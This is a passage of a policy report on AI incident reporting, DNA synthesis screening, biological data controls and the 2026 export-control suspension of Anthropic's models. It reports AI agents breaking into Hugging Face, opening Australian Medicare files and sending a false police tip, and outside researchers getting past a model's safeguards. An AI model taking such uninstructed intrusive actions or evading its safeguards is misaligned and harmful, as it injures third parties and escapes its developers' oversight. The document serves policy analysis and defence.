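Three of the practices concern reporting. Developers should first tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should then meet any legal duty to report, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The last practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA. Including near-misses is sensible because a company can learn as much from an agent that almost escaped as from one that did, before anyone is hurt.

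The channels cover different things:

| Channel | What people report | Who tells whom | Does American federal law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's disclosure programme | Software flaws | Anyone tells the CERT Coordination Center, which contacts the vendor | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | Member companies tell each other | No |
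| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, mainly those found by AI | Finders tell CISA and the Treasury, which pass on confirmed flaws | No |
| October practices | Agents' uninstructed actions and near-misses | Developers tell victims, CAISSI, the NSA and sometimes the public | Only where older laws on cyber incidents apply |

Some developers have further duties under the EU's code of practice and American state laws, which a later section covers. NIST intends to revise its general guide to handling incidents and to look at how organisations should share evidence about AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST is also considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, which would help with harm that doesn't involve a break-in.

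### The Hugging Face breach

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how organisations shared warnings before the October practices existed. From 11 to 13 July, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, published theirs. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

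The victim raised the alarm, and the developer took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own part in it. Better monitoring, which the October practices ask for, might have shortened that week. A reporting rule wouldn't have, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The outside reports are more encouraging. They came 37 days after OpenAI's discovery, and METR could examine how the agents had reasoned and worked together, which Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own records.

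### The Australian Medicare files

The second warning took much longer. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government in September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the interval at 84 days.

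The figure starts at the breach, not when OpenAI noticed it, so it may include delays in both detection and notification. The article's other examples have the same ambiguity. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. But after 20 July, OpenAI knew its agents could break into outside systems unnoticed, which was a strong reason to search its older records.

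Many organisations delete their security records after 90 days. After a delay of 84 days, such an organisation would have had six days left to save evidence of the breach. By comparison, an American law of 2022 sets a limit of 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The duty falls on the operator that was attacked, and the 72 hours start when it discovers the incident, so the law is little help if the operator doesn't know about the attack.

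Under the October practices, OpenAI should have told Australia directly, but nothing in them would have made it do so, and a report to CAISSI or the NSA wouldn't necessarily have reached Canberra. The Mitiga article also criticises the practices for serving AI laboratories and neglecting the organisations their agents hit, most of which were not running any agent themselves. The author sells security services to such organisations, and the estimate of more than 80 incidents is his own, while four developers have disclosed roughly 30. But his complaint about the definition is sound, because a hospital that loses its files needs to know just as quickly when an outsider tricked the agent as when the agent acted without instructions.

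### Why companies and agencies hold back

Warnings are sometimes slow because sharing them can be legally risky. Competition law makes companies wary of exchanging information with rivals, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that uncertainty about the law had seriously hampered the sharing of test results. This is probably the easiest barrier to lower. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and they could say the same about sharing information on other dangers from AI.

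Liability is a harder problem because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. The October practices call for developers to share timelines and transcripts with victims, but in her account of them, the lawyer advises companies to have counsel direct their investigations, where appropriate, so the findings stay privileged. She also expects courts and insurers to treat the voluntary practices as a measure of reasonable conduct. That could push careless companies to follow them, but it could also make others reluctant to record how far they fell short.

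The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat information from lawsuits, antitrust claims and some regulatory action, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle depends on the law and would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Wiley Rein advises companies to look for protection in Gold Eagle's contracts as well. A warning that a model can help design a toxin probably isn't cyber threat information, so the law would do little to protect companies that share warnings about biological risks.

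Classification blocks warnings in both directions between governments and AI companies. An agency can't tell a company which pathogen a terrorist group is seeking if nobody at the company has a security clearance. A company may also be unable to warn the government if its model works out something classified, such as a detail of nuclear weapon design. Employees who receive or pass on that answer might commit a crime, and checking whether it is right might also be illegal. The company's safest choice is then to say nothing, even though everyone else would be safer if it reported the problem.

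Companies also keep quiet to protect trade secrets and their reputations, and they doubt that others will guard what they share. Trust fell further after the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Whatever the merits of the government's order, a developer that finds a weakness in its own model now has to wonder whether reporting it will mean losing a product.

### A fusion centre for AI threats

Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a standing centre where the government and AI companies would pool information. Companies would provide suspicious usage patterns, risky prompts and answers, and capability test results, but not logs that identify users. Intelligence agencies would provide what they know about who is seeking which weapons. Staff with security clearances would combine the two, run classified tests on models and send warnings to those who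 can act on them.

Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several American agencies under legal limits on the use of data about Americans. Her proposed centre would not collect intelligence or do police work. Firewalls would stop the government from using a company's reports to punish it, and companies would help run the centre. The centre would also write shorter versions of its reports, with secret sources removed, for people without a security clearance. She would start with biology, where she sees the largest gap.

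The proposal would let someone combine the clues that developers and agencies hold separately. It would also establish, before a crisis, who may receive a sensitive finding. Neither Gold Eagle nor the Forum does this, because Gold Eagle handles software flaws and the Forum doesn't have the government's secrets.

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks the government can share threat information without a new agency or law. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she says CISA did a version of this through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials exchanged sensitive information and planned together. Her approach would be quicker than creating an agency or passing a law, and people already know how to do it. But CISA has lost staff and partnerships since she left, and its experience is in computer security,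 not biological weapons.

The hardest part of Hersman's plan is the firewall, the government's promise not to punish a company for what it reports. The same government ordered Anthropic's models offline, and officials can change their minds, so companies would reasonably want the promise written into a statute. Hersman puts speed first and warns against solutions that need new authorities or complex negotiations, but she accepts that relief from export controls may need legislation. The ban on punitive use should be legislated too. Civil liberties also need a statute, because a prompt can reveal who wrote it even after the name is removed.

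Membership would also be narrow. Security clearances go to American citizens, and many researchers at AI companies are foreign. Small developers may have nobody to send, and a board of the largest companies could favour rules that suit those companies. Allies would join later through a network of similar bodies, perhaps beginning with Britain and the other English-speaking countries that share intelligence. Until then, an Australian agency would depend on the developer to tell it that an AI agent had opened its files.

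A small centre for biology, housed in an existing institution and with a legal ban on punitive use of the warnings it receives, seems worth trying. Its effect would be much easier to judge if it recorded from the first day how long each warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. Moussouris asked the Treasury to establish a similar baseline for Gold Eagle before anyone claims that the clearinghouse has helped.

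## Screening DNA orders and biological training data

A warning about a dangerous biological design has to reach someone who can stop it from being made, often a DNA supplier. Making a virus or toxin from a design usually requires buying synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a digital sequence. AI models that specialise in biology also depend on particular data, and the scientists who produce those data can decide how widely to share them. Governments, suppliers and researchers can therefore act on the sale of DNA and the sharing of data, neither of which AI companies control.

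### Why DNA suppliers matter

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written for the think tank Institute for Progress by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, draws on a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other things that could be controlled, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA looked the most promising because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it, and because only about 200 companies in the world make DNA as long as a gene. A DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, also gives some idea of the customer's purpose.

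Price no longer stops many people from buying the DNA to make a virus. When scientists first built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002, the genetic material cost $300,000, and the equivalent now costs less than $1,000. Turning that DNA into a working virus is still difficult, as the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial found. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says scientists can also alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. She considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which also help against natural outbreaks.

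### The five steps of a check

Synthesis screening starts with the supplier confirming who the customer is and looking for signs of a legitimate purpose, such as a university post or a record of publications. These customer checks are the expensive part of screening because staff do much of the work by hand. IFP cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was similarly or more accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. A researcher who buys from three companies also goes through three checks, which a shared credential could reduce to one.

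The supplier then runs the ordered sequence through software that compares it with known pathogens and toxins. Good software is free, so cost is a poor reason to skip this step. Deciding what to flag is harder. Only about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, and few of them could cause a disaster, but suppliers have worked from different lists. An industry-backed group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has now classified more than 1.1 million sequences to give suppliers a common list. Comparing sequences with a list works less well for proteins redesigned by AI, a weakness that Microsoft and its partners exposed in 2025.

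The company escalates a match to staff, who look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before it decides whether to make the DNA. Most matches presumably come from people with good reasons, such as vaccine developers. Gammack, who heads a supplier that does this work, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that it is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale.

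The last two steps are to keep a record of the order and to report a suspicious one to the authorities. How much they add, when a refused buyer can try the next supplier, can be worked out. Suppose a share $c$ of suppliers screen, each of those catches a dangerous order with probability $e$, and a refusal ends the attempt with probability $r$, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. Otherwise the buyer tries again with a supplier chosen at random. The chance $P$ that the buyer eventually succeeds satisfies $P = (1-ce) + ce(1-r)P$, so

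$$P = \frac{1-ce}{1-ce(1-r)}$$

With $e$ at 90%, the results are as follows. The values are illustrations, not measurements.

| Suppliers that screen | Refusals never end the attempt | One refusal in five ends it | One refusal in two ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 66% | 44% |
| All | 100% | 36% | 18% |

If refused buyers always keep trying, they eventually succeed even when every supplier screens, because each check misses one dangerous order in ten. IFP's fuller model also includes attackers who are deterred before they order and attackers who find out which suppliers don't screen. In that model, screening helps little until more than 50 to 60% of suppliers take part, after which the benefit rises rapidly, so IFP wants at least 80% to take part by 2030. IFP also advises against publishing lists of companies that screen, so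 that attackers remain unsure which ones do.

### Who runs the checks

For most of the past two decades, DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the effort partly to 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that hadn't vetted the order adequately. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. Members now include large companies in the United States, Europe, Britain and China.

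IBBIS, the non-profit that controls access to the data from Microsoft's study, offers free, open-source software for checking sequences and resources for checking customers. It also leads a group that tries to align screening standards across countries. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for screening orders, ISO 20688-2, in 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Governments mostly issued advice until 2024.

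There is no reliable figure for the share of orders that suppliers screen. The consortium has claimed that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, but that is its own estimate and doesn't measure how well they screen. IFP reports that a 2025 study found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed the study's methods, but IFP says three unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Outsiders can't examine those studies, and Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so it has a stake in the answer. In 2025, IFP's writers had a fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them why they wanted it.

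DNA companies that don't screen orders save money, and they are unlikely to pay for any harm because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. They also take orders away from more careful companies. This is why suppliers such as Gammack's have asked for binding rules.

### American rules from 2024 to 2026

On 29 April 2024 the White House published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under it, anyone with a federal grant for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to screen orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), they had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and a stricter standard was due in October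 2026. But suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and no inspector checked whether they did.

The executive order of 5 May 2025 that cancelled the policy on risky experiments also told officials to revise or replace this framework by early August 2025, with stronger enforcement. Officials had 180 days to propose ways of covering privately funded buyers. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the promise of legislative proposals but urged the White House to involve Congress sooner.

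The replacement took 15 months longer than the order allowed. In the meantime, suppliers couldn't be sure which parts of the old framework still applied. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on 2 October that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble, although the government had not issued the promised guidance.

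The White House finally published its new policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains the main changes. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening software's operators must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't drop a case without the authorities knowing. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline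 use.

A researcher who commits a breach can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. The government can also use its law against defrauding the state. These penalties are a much stronger incentive to comply than a supplier's signed declaration.

The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027. It doesn't bind private companies or individuals who take no federal research money, so suppliers that serve only these customers don't have to change their practices. It encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for all the work. Kevin Esvelt of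 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy, but he finds some of its key wording vague and expects the policy to burden each institution's biosafety staff.

### A law for everyone else

Only Congress can cover the whole American market. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and include foreign sales. A statute would also be harder to reverse than the November policy, which a future president could withdraw.

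In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter with life scientists and former White House officials, calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. The AI companies have good reasons to worry about misuse, but this rule is also unusually easy for them to support because DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

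Rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished:

| Place | Position in November 2026 | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New policy, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | Buyers can lose funding for up to five years; fraud law may also apply |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though the guidance asks all suppliers to | None |
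| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | If adopted, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though some large suppliers have joined the consortium | None |

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, British guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer and have them update their information every 18 months. Some orders also require proof that the customer may legally hold the sequence. IFP says that the British government's 2025 biological security strategy made compulsory screening a priority, and cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on it. That figure depends on guesses about how likely a man-made pandemic is and how many such pandemics screening would prevent.

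American screening rules also influence foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, which gives foreign suppliers a reason to comply. IFP spoke to a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. But this incentive is weaker while the policy covers only federally funded buyers. China has about a third of the world's suppliers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes putting screening on the agenda of the two governments' AI talks. Screening would be easier to agree on than limits on AI models, because neither side would have to hold back its own AI industry.

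Even universal screening will need regular updates. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio say that advances in laboratory techniques and AI agents have already forced them to change their strategy. They remain optimistic about better software but accept that they might one day have to give screening a lower priority. They are also starting work on contract laboratories and suppliers of other biological materials.

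### What Evo 2's developers left out

Screening deals with a design after someone has produced it. Developers can also try to make a model worse at producing dangerous designs by controlling its training data. The best-known attempt is Evo 2, an open-weight model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released in February 2025. Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. It was trained on more than nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life.

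Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) out of its training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. In their tests, Evo 2 was poor at recognising the excluded viruses' genomes, did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, and produced essentially random output when asked to write such proteins. It remained strong at other tasks, such as judging whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease.

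The protection was incomplete. James Black and colleagues later trained the model further on sequences from human viruses and found that this restored some of the missing ability, though performance was modest. This is unsurprising, since the viral genomes are public. Leaving out data still means that an attacker needs more expertise than it takes to make a simple request, and developers can leave it out without monitoring users.

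The missing viral data also limits research. Evo 2 is of little use to scientists who want to forecast which flu mutations will weaken a vaccine, or to plant virologists. The same is probably true for developers of gene therapies, who often use disabled human viruses to carry genes into cells. These researchers can add the data themselves, but that takes time and skill. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects this affected. Work on bacterial viruses, which could help treat infections, went ahead. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working bacterial viruses.

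### Graded levels for biological data

Leaving data out of one model does much less if the next developer can download the same data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data themselves, with five Biosecurity Data Levels modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Data at the lowest level are open to all, and the controls become stricter as the data become more likely to give a model dangerous abilities. The main concern is data that connect a virus's genes to what it does, such as how easily it spreads.

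Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares this to the handling of sensitive health records, which researchers can study under certain conditions. Most biological data would stay open. Restrictions would apply only to a small share of newly produced data, because nobody can recall data that is already public. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general aim of keeping such data from harmful uses of AI, after a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference.

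The proposal makes sense because good data are scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, notes that well-curated datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein structures. A model can't easily learn from genomes alone what makes a virus spread, and measuring it takes expensive experiments. Before the work begins, the funders of those experiments could set conditions for sharing the data.

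The most serious objection is that the controls could slow research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, considers how they would have worked in early 2020. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome that January, and vaccine makers started work within days. Laboratories around the world then raced to learn how the virus entered cells and which mutations mattered, producing the sort of data that the upper levels are meant to cover. An emergency exemption could solve this, but someone would have to write it in advance and decide who can trigger it. It would also release the most sensitive data about a virus while that virus was spreading.

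Whoever classifies a dataset also has to predict what a future model could learn from it, perhaps in combination with other datasets, and could easily get this wrong. Scientists at small or poor institutions may find it harder to get approved, as they do with AI companies' access programmes. Data levels in one country wouldn't stop a laboratory abroad from publishing similar measurements. The danger is also uncertain. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, although he thinks they and policymakers are unprepared for it. That uncertainty is a reason to start with a very small restricted category and widen it if tests show that the data make a real difference.

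Controls on data could be combined with controls on the specialised models trained on that data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access to each tool's risk. Academic teams often can't afford to run a service for outside users, so NTI also wants funders to provide cheap computing to those that restrict access properly. Without that help, publishing a model's weights is often the easiest way for a small laboratory to share its work.

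### The protein designers' promises

In March 2024 more than 90 researchers who build or use AI tools to design new proteins, such as medicines and enzymes, published voluntary commitments. They included David Baker of the University of Washington, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to do more harm than good, to help assess the risks of AI systems and to report worrying practices. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to support better screening. The number of signatories later passed 170.

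It is hard to tell how much effect the commitments have had. They provide for no inspector or penalties, and nobody has published a count of how many signatories kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of those tools predate the commitments, and many are harmless enough to need no safeguards, so the figure doesn't show that signatories broke them.

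The promise on buying DNA has progressed furthest. It was easy to keep because it required scientists to choose a supplier, not to give up any research. By signing it, they also showed that customers would accept screening. Baker also signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The November policy makes this promise a condition of funding for signatories who work in the United States on federal grants.

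## Export controls and orders to suspend a model

Export control law binds everyone in the United States, unlike the new rules on DNA orders, which bind only researchers who take federal money and the companies that supply them. People who break export control law can go to prison. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models within hours. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed this, partly because earlier governments had deliberately kept export controls away from open science.

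### The 1985 directive

In 1982, scientists withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected that the Soviet Union might learn from them. Universities protested, and on 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary work and product development. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Officials may not restrict how scientists carry out or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows it.

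Researchers therefore know whether a result is restricted, because an official who wants it kept secret has to say so formally. But the directive offers no option between secrecy and freedom to publish. This is one reason the American advisory board could only recommend leaving details out of the bird flu papers. The Dutch government could use export controls. In 2012 it made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published his experiments, and it granted the licence that April.

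NSDD-189 doesn't protect a company that trains a model with its own money and keeps the results to itself. It also allows restrictions set by statute, including export control law, so the limits that matter most for AI are in the export rules.

### Published information, fundamental research and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Two exclusions protect open science. The first covers published information, which anyone may obtain and share, such as material from a library, an open conference or a website. The second covers the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A university that lets a sponsor veto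 publication can lose this protection.

The second exclusion covers what the research produces but not the tools researchers use. If a laboratory needs a controlled machine or program for its work, the controls on that tool still apply.

Export controls can apply even if a tool never leaves the country. A *deemed export* occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, which includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas may therefore need the same licence to explain a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian colleague as to send the plans to India. Chris McGuire, a former State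 Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted new technology controls from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed AI models on the control list, but Gomes points out that it left out weights that developers had made public. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later, although lawyers still disagree about whether it is rescinded or merely unenforced. Oddly, a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, can still require a licence, while published weights remain outside the regulations, like other published technology.

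Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for exempting open weights from controls: nobody can contain them after publication. But this exemption leaves the government with most control over the models that are easiest to supervise, whose developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. In principle, a developer could escape a licence requirement by publishing its weights, which would make misuse easier, but a company that sells access to its model has strong commercial reasons not to.

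### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Like the later 5.2 versions, the two shared one underlying model, with stricter filters on the public Fable. Only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to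 fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as covering foreigners "wherever located", so it included Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

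The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationalities in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public draft or comment period. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which ruled out using its own testing framework to create a compulsory licence. Lutnick relied on other laws, so he didn't formally contradict the order, but companies that had read it had little reason to expect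 his letter.

### The return, 26 June to 1 July

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but not mentioning Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies benefited.

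The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day. Press estimates of the interruption range from two to three weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

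### The government's reasons

Lutnick's official reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. In his letter, he didn't explain how they would get them or why he had to act that day.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, gave a fuller account. According to Rozenshtein, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, that this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In this account, the order was a reluctant last resort.

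Officials may also have had reasons they didn't give. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the government approved 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released.

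A separate report claimed that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that this claim rests on a single source and notes that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said that officials had given it only spoken evidence. It called the weakness narrow and said the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company also argued that requiring every developer to withdraw models over such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

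The last point is the easiest to defend, since UK AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Comparing the model with its rivals is also the right way to judge marginal risk. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on the public models.

The comparison doesn't answer every concern officials might have had. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so a small gap in them might have been a sign of a larger and more dangerous one. Anthropic replied that the American government, UK AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, officials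 changed their minds within three days because of a finding that the company says added little.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the government make the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had declared the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a public standard for every company would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

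### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. This is unlikely to count as a "release" of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treat remote use of software as outside its rules, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

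The government has two plausible replies. Customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access may give away more than it seems to. Some answers might also count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter covered both models in full, not particular kinds of answer. The regulation he cited on military intelligence also names specific countries, whereas he restricted access for people from everywhere.

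Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told *Fortune* that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Unless a court or Congress settles whether such an order is legal, the department can issue another.

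### What ended the dispute

The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four commitments: to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quickly report serious weaknesses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

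Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement also inconveniences honest users. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. If they were right about the old ones, the order improved the safeguards only modestly. The government gained more from the promises of early access and information.

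With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

1. How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
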